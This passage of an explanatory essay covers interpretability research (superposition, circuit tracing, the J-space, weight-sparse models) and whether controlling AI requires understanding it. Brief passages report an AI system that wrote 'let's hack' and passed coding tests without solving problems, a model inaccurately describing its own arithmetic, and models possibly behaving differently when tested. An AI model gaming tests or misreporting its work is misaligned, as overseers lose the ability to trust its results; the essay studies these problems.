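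| Feature | Direction | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-employment | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Vehicle purchase | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Divorce | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Inheritance | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 responds to all five features, so an engineer who studied only that unit would struggle to tell what it represents. An activation of 0.31 could come from self-employment or from an inheritance.

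Later layers can still recover the feature. They score each feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. An application that mentions only a missed payment produces activations of 1 and 0, so the scores are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each score and turns anything negative into zero, only the missed payment's score remains above zero.

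The man who wants a van has also missed a payment, so his application contains two of the features. Their activations add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly in the direction of self-employment. The same procedure therefore detects self-employment, which he never mentioned, but doesn't detect the van or the missed payment.

Such mistakes are rare if the features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of applications, about 5% of applications contain exactly one feature and 0.1% contain more than one. If each appeared in half of applications, 81% would contain more than one, and the arrangement would be useless.

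Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves. They trained networks of the form

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

to reproduce their own input. Here x lists the features present, W squeezes them into the available units, Wᵀ scores them as above, b is a learned constant and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With five features and two units, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were common. As the researchers made the features rarer, it packed in more of them, at the cost of some interference.

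Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far this result carries over to real networks. But a layer with thousands of units has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has units, so a large network could represent that many features. A single parameter would then have no meaning on its own, because it connects two units that each carry a little of many features.

### Separating the features

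If features are directions, researchers can try to find the directions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and for a smaller model with 18 layers. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers that process the information at each token. The researchers ran each model on a large body of text and recorded the activations going into and out of the processing layers. They then trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs by adding up features from a long list, with as few features active as possible. Training minimised

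L = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the layers' real outputs y and the transcoder's version ŷ. The second term is the sparsity penalty, in which a is a feature's activation and ‖W‖ is the size of its contribution to the output. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The researchers choose c, which sets how quickly tanh levels off, and λ, which sets how much accuracy they will trade for fewer active features.

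The two-unit network shows why the penalty is necessary. Activations of 1 and 0 could come from a missed payment at strength 1, or from self-employment and an inheritance together, each at strength 1.62. Both explanations reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty favours the one with a single feature. That choice is right only if features are rare in the model.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at any token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text in which it is active, which takes judgement and often goes wrong. In simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature against every possible problem. They found that a feature they had thought detected any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expected their labels to be much less reliable on vaguer subjects.

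### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to trace how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

To find out, the researchers drew a graph of the features active on this prompt. A connection between two features has the strength

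contribution = activation of the first feature × weight from the first to the second

and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. The sums work out because the researchers hold the attention layers fixed and add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software therefore removes those with little influence on the answer, and researchers group similar features by hand.

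In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin".

Such a graph describes the transcoder, which may work differently from the model it imitates, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. It answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland.

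The last result is good evidence for the two-step route because the model produced the word that the graph predicted, when a crude disturbance could have produced almost any word. Lindsey and colleagues had also settled their labels and groups before running the tests.

However, the researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is an impression, since they had no fixed standard for insight and did not choose the prompts at random. The cases they published were successes, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

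The method can also show that a model has described its own calculation incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combines them. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

### How to tell whether an explanation is right

An account of a mechanism can leave out steps that matter, or include steps that the model does not take. Completeness is the share of the calculation that the account covers. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually does, which researchers test by changing something inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues measured both:

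| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Prompts on which the 18-layer model's top choice of token stays the same with the transcoder substituted | 50% |
| Completeness: input to the graph's steps that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes | 80% in one example |
| Influence that runs from prompt to answer without passing through an error node | 61% in the same example |
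| Rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of one feature on another | 0.72 |

The 50% is lower than it would be for ordinary text because the researchers left out tokens that the model predicts easily. The 80% and the 61% are consistent because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. A graph that accounts for 80% of the input at each of two steps accounts for only 64% of what passes through both.

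Cutting nodes from a graph makes it easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 87%, which fell to 70% at 55 nodes and 58% at 27. One layer after a change, the effects in the transcoder's version of the model resemble those in the real model fairly well, but the discrepancies grow with each further layer.

The method misses some of the most interesting parts of the model's mechanism. Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. That step happens in the attention layers, which the method holds fixed. Anthropic released its tools for use on open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and Neuronpedia (2026), a public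 platform for interpretability research, has since introduced circuit tracing that includes attention.

The transcoder also does badly on unusual text. On a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. This seriously limits its use for predicting a model's behaviour, because understanding the mechanism matters most when an input is unlike those already tested.

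Tests that change a model are better evidence of how it works than correlations are. Many researchers look for correlations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from a network's activations. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes probes that seemed to distinguish types of reasoning with high accuracy but were detecting differences in the format of the tasks, not in how the model processed them.

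Researchers have no agreed standard for when an explanation of a model's mechanism is good enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that researchers can replace parts of a proposed mechanism, measure the drop in performance, and so come closer to proving which algorithm a model uses. This is still not a proof, because it tests only a sample of inputs. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of full understanding, concedes that the strongest measures supporters of that goal can devise give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero". Researchers therefore rely on weaker measures that can give partial explanations some credit.

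### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI has tried training networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the parameters in small language models to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

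One task is to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single. Later, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. The circuit still does the task almost perfectly when the researchers disable everything else, and the network does badly when they disable only the circuit.

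Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages them over all the tokens so far, treating a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the same number of brackets produces a lower average when there are more tokens. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, less than a single bracket among ten. When they tested long lists, the model made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

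This is a rare case of researchers predicting an unseen failure from a learned mechanism, and it satisfies Evans and colleagues' strict definition of transparency for one small behaviour. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

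Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a weight-sparse transformer a person could understand one parameter at a time. They set a parameter to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the parameter mattered. The rule passed if restoring the parameter only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage to the predictions, and restoring it only everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

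In two sparse models, a rule for when a parameter matters passed reliably on fresh text for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero parameters, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. These figures depend heavily on how strict the test is. In the better of the sparse models, 35% of the parameters passed on a single piece of fresh text, but only 15% passed reliably across ten. Passing also shows only limited understanding, because the rule does not explain what the parameter contributes.

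### The J-space

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude, a large commercial model, has a small set of internal activity patterns, each linked to a word, that it uses in multi-step reasoning. Anthropic calls this set the J-space. Nobody designed it, and it was already present after the first stage of training.

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how to find these patterns. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h would alter the activations in the network's final layer, now and at later tokens. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. The average matters because it separates what an activation generally inclines the model to say from its effect in one particular text. They could then convert the activations at any layer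 into a probability for each token:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table that turns final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears partway through the layers, although the model outputs only "8". When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

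The researchers also replaced "France" with "China" in four prompts that asked for the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same change produced "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". This goes further than the Dallas experiment because it shows that one representation serves several calculations. The method also takes much less work than tracing a graph by hand. Outsiders can check it because Anthropic published the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

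Another experiment shows how much the method leaves out. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, although anyone relying on the J-space alone would have predicted French.

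Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. Removing the J-space reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, but the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The basic method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. It also identifies intermediate results, such as "spider" on the way to "8", without showing how the network calculates one from the other.

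### What the field can deliver

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that interpretability research would produce the equivalent of a brain scan for AI, which could check a finished model for a wide range of faults. He was willing to bet that it would exist within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive sooner. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

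Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor any other current approach was on course to show with high confidence that a very capable system is safe. The tools make errors that are hard to measure, and researchers who find nothing wrong cannot be sure they have not missed something. Nanda still thought interpretability worth pursuing as one safeguard among several.

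These positions are closer than they sound, because a tool that finds most faults may still be a poor way to rule them out. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and a scan detects 80% of such faults with no false alarms. A clean scan lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. That reduction would be useful, but few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of a serious fault. A second scan that missed different faults could lower the chance to about 0.4%, which is a reason to use several safeguards. Nobody knows the real detection rate, though researchers can estimate it by planting faults in models. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

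By then Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had begun to change course. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, did worse than simple probes at recognising harmful requests unlike those in the training data, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It proposed starting from practical safety problems, measuring progress on tasks where success is easy to check, and using the simplest method that works.

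Others had also lost some of their early optimism. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recalls that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and different teams were producing different maps of the same model. Such disagreement is a worse problem than incompleteness, because if two lists of features reconstruct a model's activations equally well, the features may reflect the method as much as the model. Anthropic has nevertheless kept developing sparse autoencoders, as its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* shows.

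Supporters of the ambitious goal answer that the field has rewarded impressive-looking results over rigorous ones, and should raise its standards before it gives up. OpenAI's account of a quotation-mark circuit supports their case because it almost completely explains something a network learned by itself. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would produce explanations that are accurate but too long for anyone to follow. AI could help write and check these explanations, as it did for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, but if only another AI system could follow them, people still would not understand the model.

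So far the pragmatists have the stronger case on what works on large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. They think it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The J-space fits the pragmatic approach well because it gives researchers a quick, useful view of part of a model without a full account of how the model works.

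### Which of Lipton's levels the evidence reaches

No one can work through a large model's whole computation by hand in a reasonable time, and this research doesn't change that. A person could work through the nine connections of the quotation-mark circuit, but that circuit is a tiny part of a small model.

Most of the progress has been towards decomposability. Researchers can now attach meanings to many features of a large model and confirm some of those meanings by changing the features and watching the output. But Lipton's standard applies to every part of a model, down to single parameters. In the ordinary networks that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, fewer than 2% of the sampled parameters had even a reliable rule for when they mattered. The features with meanings also belong to a partial reconstruction of the model, which leaves out much of how attention works. Large models are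 therefore decomposable only in places, mostly where researchers have studied a particular behaviour.

Algorithmic transparency has advanced least. Gao and colleagues could make training produce smaller circuits, but they had to analyse the trained network to learn what the circuits did. Anthropic likewise discovered the J-space by examining trained models, and nobody had predicted it from the training procedure.

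## Whether control requires transparency

Researchers have explained only a small part of how large language models work. If controlling a system requires that somebody understand how it turns inputs into outputs, then nobody controls these models now. A weaker claim is that such understanding improves control. Many arguments for transparency support only the weaker claim, so people might still be able to control an opaque system by other means.

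At least one part of control, the ability to stop a system, does not require transparency. Knight Capital could have disconnected its order router without knowing what was wrong with it. People can also learn much of what a system is doing by watching its outputs and their effects. Predicting what it will do is harder without knowing how it works, because a good record on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

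### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of formula that many lenders use. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

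The researchers were also testing a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them that care.

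Testing the model on more hospital records would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, and 25% would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk will look accurate on the records, because doctors admitted nearly all of these patients. If hospitals then sent 1,000 of them home based on the model's prediction, about 200 more would die.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, for example, so a network might rate them as safe to send home. The researchers rejected the networks and chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct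 it by changing one number.

About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which held 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact and ten terms for pairs of facts:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + pair terms

Doctors can plot each curve to see how the estimated risk changes with, say, age or temperature. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, says the new model is as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

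The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody on the original project had noticed these last two patterns, even though the project had used a readable model. A readable model makes such errors possible to find, but someone still has to look at the right term and know enough medicine to doubt it.

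*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) argues that correcting the asthma term doesn't fix the model's main fault. The model estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but doctors wanted to know how likely they were to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients, but the assumption was wrong for asthma patients. Setting the asthma term to zero, as *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests, would give these patients an average risk estimate, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates an edit with the same effect. Their risk at home is well above average, so the estimate would still be too low, and every other term would still describe patients in hospital.

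Lasko and colleagues nevertheless credit the readable model with exposing the problem. Recognising the pattern as dangerous took knowledge of the mechanism and of how hospitals treat asthma. With the same medical knowledge, the researchers could have found the pattern in an opaque network by changing the asthma entry in each record and running the network again. A computer could easily run this test for all 46 facts and all 1,035 pairs. The test is much harder to run on a language model that reads a doctor's notes, because the notes have no fixed list of entries to change.

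### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for decisions with serious consequences, people should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She points out that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it. People cannot rely on an explanation in any particular case if it is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which ones.

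Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate the risk that somebody will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account, but Rudin thinks many may not know that the score leaves it out.

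She reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can apply these rules in seconds, and a defendant can see that they count his age and sex against him and argue that they should not.

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of well-organised, meaningful facts. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than the choice of method did.

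The pneumonia data only partly support her. The readable model from 2015 beat the opaque ones tested alongside it, but the logistic regression available in the 1990s performed much worse than neural networks on one dataset. Hospitals that insisted on a readable model at that time would have given up some accuracy.

Rudin's argument also applies only when somebody can build a readable model for the task. A bank can score loans with a few dozen meaningful facts and probably lose little accuracy. Nobody has built a readable model that drafts contracts or writes software as well as a large language model. Her argument is therefore a good reason to keep language models out of lending decisions, but it offers little help with tasks that only they can do.

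### What the good regulator theorem proves

A theorem from cybernetics seems to support the strong claim. Its authors, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, summarised it in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep its outcomes steady. They measured unsteadiness by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

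Suppose half of all mornings are cold and half are mild. Without heating, a house reaches 20°C on mild mornings and 12°C on cold ones. With heating, it reaches 20°C on cold mornings too. If a controller heats the house on a random half of cold mornings, the house reaches 20°C on 75% of all mornings and 12°C on 25%, so the entropy of the indoor temperature is 0.81 bits. If it heats the house on every cold morning, the entropy is zero.

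Conant and Ashby proved that choosing at random between actions with different outcomes never beats the best fixed choice. If two actions have the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this matching of actions to states a model.

A model in this sense can contain very little. The heating controller needs only two instructions, to heat the house when it is cold outside and to do nothing when it is mild, and no information about boilers or insulation. The theorem also ranks outcomes only by how steady they are. A controller that never used the heating and opened the windows on mild mornings might keep the house at 12°C all year, and it would count as equally good.

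The theorem therefore does not prove that people must understand a system's mechanism to control it. Bank managers who suspend their lending software whenever defaults pass 3% are matching an action to a state without needing to know how the software works. But a regulator must distinguish states that require different actions. Defaults appear months after the bank makes the loans, so until then managers who watch only defaults cannot tell whether the software is faulty. Understanding how it works might help them tell sooner.

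### Drugs and the case for reliability

Medicine is a counterexample to the strong claim that control requires transparency. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. They have relied on experience and, later, on randomised trials. Relying on theories about mechanisms has sometimes led to worse treatment. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, removing the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop cancer returning. Trials eventually found that less drastic operations worked as well.

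Some writers conclude that preferring an interpretable medical model to a more accurate opaque one could be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even when opaque ones are more accurate, and that designers should take this into account. In practice, an accurate model does no good if doctors ignore it. But this argument would no longer apply if doctors came to trust opaque models, as they trust lithium without fully knowing how it works.

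Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), defend a more general view called computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in trusting a computer simulation they cannot follow if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this can come from checking the simulation against its equations and against data, testing whether its results hold when the assumptions change, reviewing the record of earlier simulations, and consulting experts.

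Reliability, however, is always limited to some range of cases. The pneumonia model was reliable for patients in hospital, but the project wanted to use it for patients who would be at home. To rely on a model's good record in new cases, people need a reason to think those cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. For a physical simulation, the theory behind its equations often provides that reason. A learned lending model has no such theory, so knowing its mechanism is more valuable.

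Drug trials partly avoid this difficulty because they measure what happens to patients who take the drug. A trial in which a model decided which pneumonia patients went home could have exposed the asthma error, but perhaps only after some of those patients had died. Reading the rule exposed the error without harming anyone.

Test results are also harder to rely on for AI models than for drugs. A pill sold next year will contain the same molecule as the one tested this year, but a developer may replace a model within weeks, and a sufficiently capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. Even with drugs, relying on tests is dangerous outside the group tested. Thalidomide, marketed as a safe sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 without adequate testing in pregnancy and caused malformations in some 10,000 babies.

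### People, markets and bureaucracies

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics often hold AI to a higher standard than people. Judges and loan officers give reasons for their decisions, but nobody expects them to describe the activity of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think it would be reasonable to ask AI for explanations at a similar level, in terms of goals and considerations.

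Replacing opaque software with a person does not give a bank a transparent decision-maker. But the bank knows how lending staff tend to go wrong, and it can give them reasons to behave well. A loan officer, unlike a model, may lose her job or face prosecution for misconduct.

The particular cases a decision-maker gets wrong also matter. Lipton suggests that people lose nothing by handing control to a model that makes mistakes only where they would make them too. Suppose a loan officer and a model each misjudge 50 of the same 1,000 applications. If they misjudge the same 50, the officer cannot improve on the model, but if she would have got all 50 of the model's mistakes right, the bank has a reason to keep her as a check. Both are 95% accurate in either case, so the bank cannot work out from accuracy alone whether it needs her.

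Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, extends the comparison from individuals to institutions in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He observes that people accept share prices they can neither predict nor fully explain, and that markets would be unnecessary if their results were predictable. He thinks how much opacity people should tolerate depends on their role. A driver does not need to understand an automatic gearbox, but an officer deciding whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine has identified as hostile needs to know the machine's strengths and weaknesses. Overseers, who are responsible for the risks of the whole system, have the greatest need to understand it.

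Danzig recommends treating AI systems somewhat like junior officials, whose superiors keep reviewing their work and give them more authority as they prove themselves. Organisations control officials this way without understanding their brains, which is further evidence against the strong claim. But an official stays the same person as their record builds up, whereas managers may learn little about a new version of a model from the record of the one it replaced.

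Societies can live with opaque institutions for a long time without controlling them well. Controls on markets and bureaucracies took centuries to develop, and Danzig expects there to be much less time to develop them for AI. Even with those controls, opaque mortgage securities misled investors before the financial crisis of 2008, and stricter regulation came only afterwards.

### Whether users benefit from seeing the mechanism

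Experiments have given mixed support to the weaker claim, that understanding improves control. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only which facts it used. The model used either two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. The researchers made every version give the same predictions on the apartments used for the main comparisons, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the model was presented.

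The most important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was clearly too high. People shown the formula could see why, yet in the first experiment they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who were not shown it. Those shown the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average.

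| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | None | People corrected less |
| Second | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | People corrected less |
| Third | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No difference found |
| Fourth | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected less without the warning; no difference found with it |

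People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The warning's success fits this explanation, as does the third experiment, in which people had to think about each apartment before seeing the model. The warning also helped people who could not see the formula, so a bank might gain more from flagging unusual applications than from showing its loan officers how the model works.

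The participants were members of the public doing a short task with a simple model, and experts might do better. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, including one that displayed models of the same general type as the 2015 pneumonia model.

Later research suggests that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. When a maze was hard, such explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' broader analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was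 better alone, and that adding explanations had no clear benefit.

These experiments tested people handling one case after another. The pneumonia researchers had much more time, knew the subject, and were looking for faults before the model affected any patient. The weaker claim is therefore much better supported for people who inspect a model before use than for people who work with its outputs.

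### Judgement about opaque systems

Wood and Rebera argue that, by default, people should not use a model whose mechanism nobody can adequately inspect. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress deplete. In their main example, a military commander should hand decisions to an opaque system only if she expects that she would otherwise run out of judgement before the important decisions are over, and if she has no people or predictable software to take on the work. They suggest that a commander who has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day has delegated too much.

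That last test seems unwise, because a commander with no judgement left cannot deal with a surprise. The person deciding whether to delegate may also be too tired to decide well. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by proposing that superiors withdraw opaque systems from people unfit to use them. They also compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who learns to read small signs in an animal's behaviour. But an operator rarely has as long with one version of a model as a handler has with one animal, which can be years. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether operators trained this way make better decisions.

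Wood and Rebera hold that a user can set sensible limits on an opaque system without fully understanding its mechanism, but needs some idea of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. People who lack even that should not use it, and those who know only a little should set tighter limits. A bank that knows only a little about its lending agent could cap it at £5,000 a loan and £100,000 a day. If the payments system enforces those caps, they will limit the bank's losses whatever the model outputs, but they will not stop the agent refusing people who should have had a loan.

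## What verifying a system's behaviour requires

A bank that caps its lending agent at £5,000 a loan and £100,000 a day can make sure the caps work, even if nobody there understands the model inside the agent. This takes several kinds of checking. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann separate specification, validation and verification, and use "assurance" for the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as expected.

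The specification is an exact statement of how the system should behave, in this case the two caps. Validation means checking that the specification captures what people need. The bank might find that it doesn't, because the agent could obey both caps while making 20 loans of £5,000 to the same man. Verification means checking that the payments system enforces the caps as written. Assurance covers all of this and evidence that engineers designed and built the system properly.

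A system can meet its specification and still be useless. Casper and Mindermann describe an AI system that looked for flaws in how its developers scored its programming. It wrote "let's hack" and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The tests were a poor statement of what the developers wanted, so running them more carefully would not have helped.

### The three parts of a verification claim

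Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a system against its specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain that it needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. The resulting claim is that this system, in an environment that satisfies these assumptions, has this property. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes it as

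E, M ⊨ P

where E is the environment, M the system and P the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". If the claim is false, verification software can often produce a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the system violates the property.

The payments system's compliance with the daily cap is simple enough to prove by hand. Let T be the total paid out so far today. The system starts each day with T = 0 and pays a loan of £a only if T + a ≤ 100,000, after which T becomes T + a. The total is therefore within the cap at the start of the day and remains within it after each payment, so it never exceeds £100,000. This proof assumes nothing about the agent and covers every possible sequence of loans it might approve, whereas testers could try only some of them.

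The proof assumes that the payments system handles one loan at a time. Suppose the system has paid out £94,000 when two loans of £5,000 arrive together. Two copies of the program each read £94,000, calculate that a new total of £99,000 is within the cap, and pay. This brings the total to £104,000, which exceeds the cap even though every step of the proof is correct, because the system handled both loans at once.

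A claim about a learned model also needs assumptions about data. The bank might want to prove that its default estimates are right on average to within one percentage point. No model could achieve this for every imaginable population of applicants, so the bank would have to state which future applicants the claim covers. Wing asks how anyone can trust such a statement, since it describes data that nobody has seen. She also notes that people may never manage to formalise some of the properties they want, which they would have to do before formally verifying them.

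### A robot that must never strike a person

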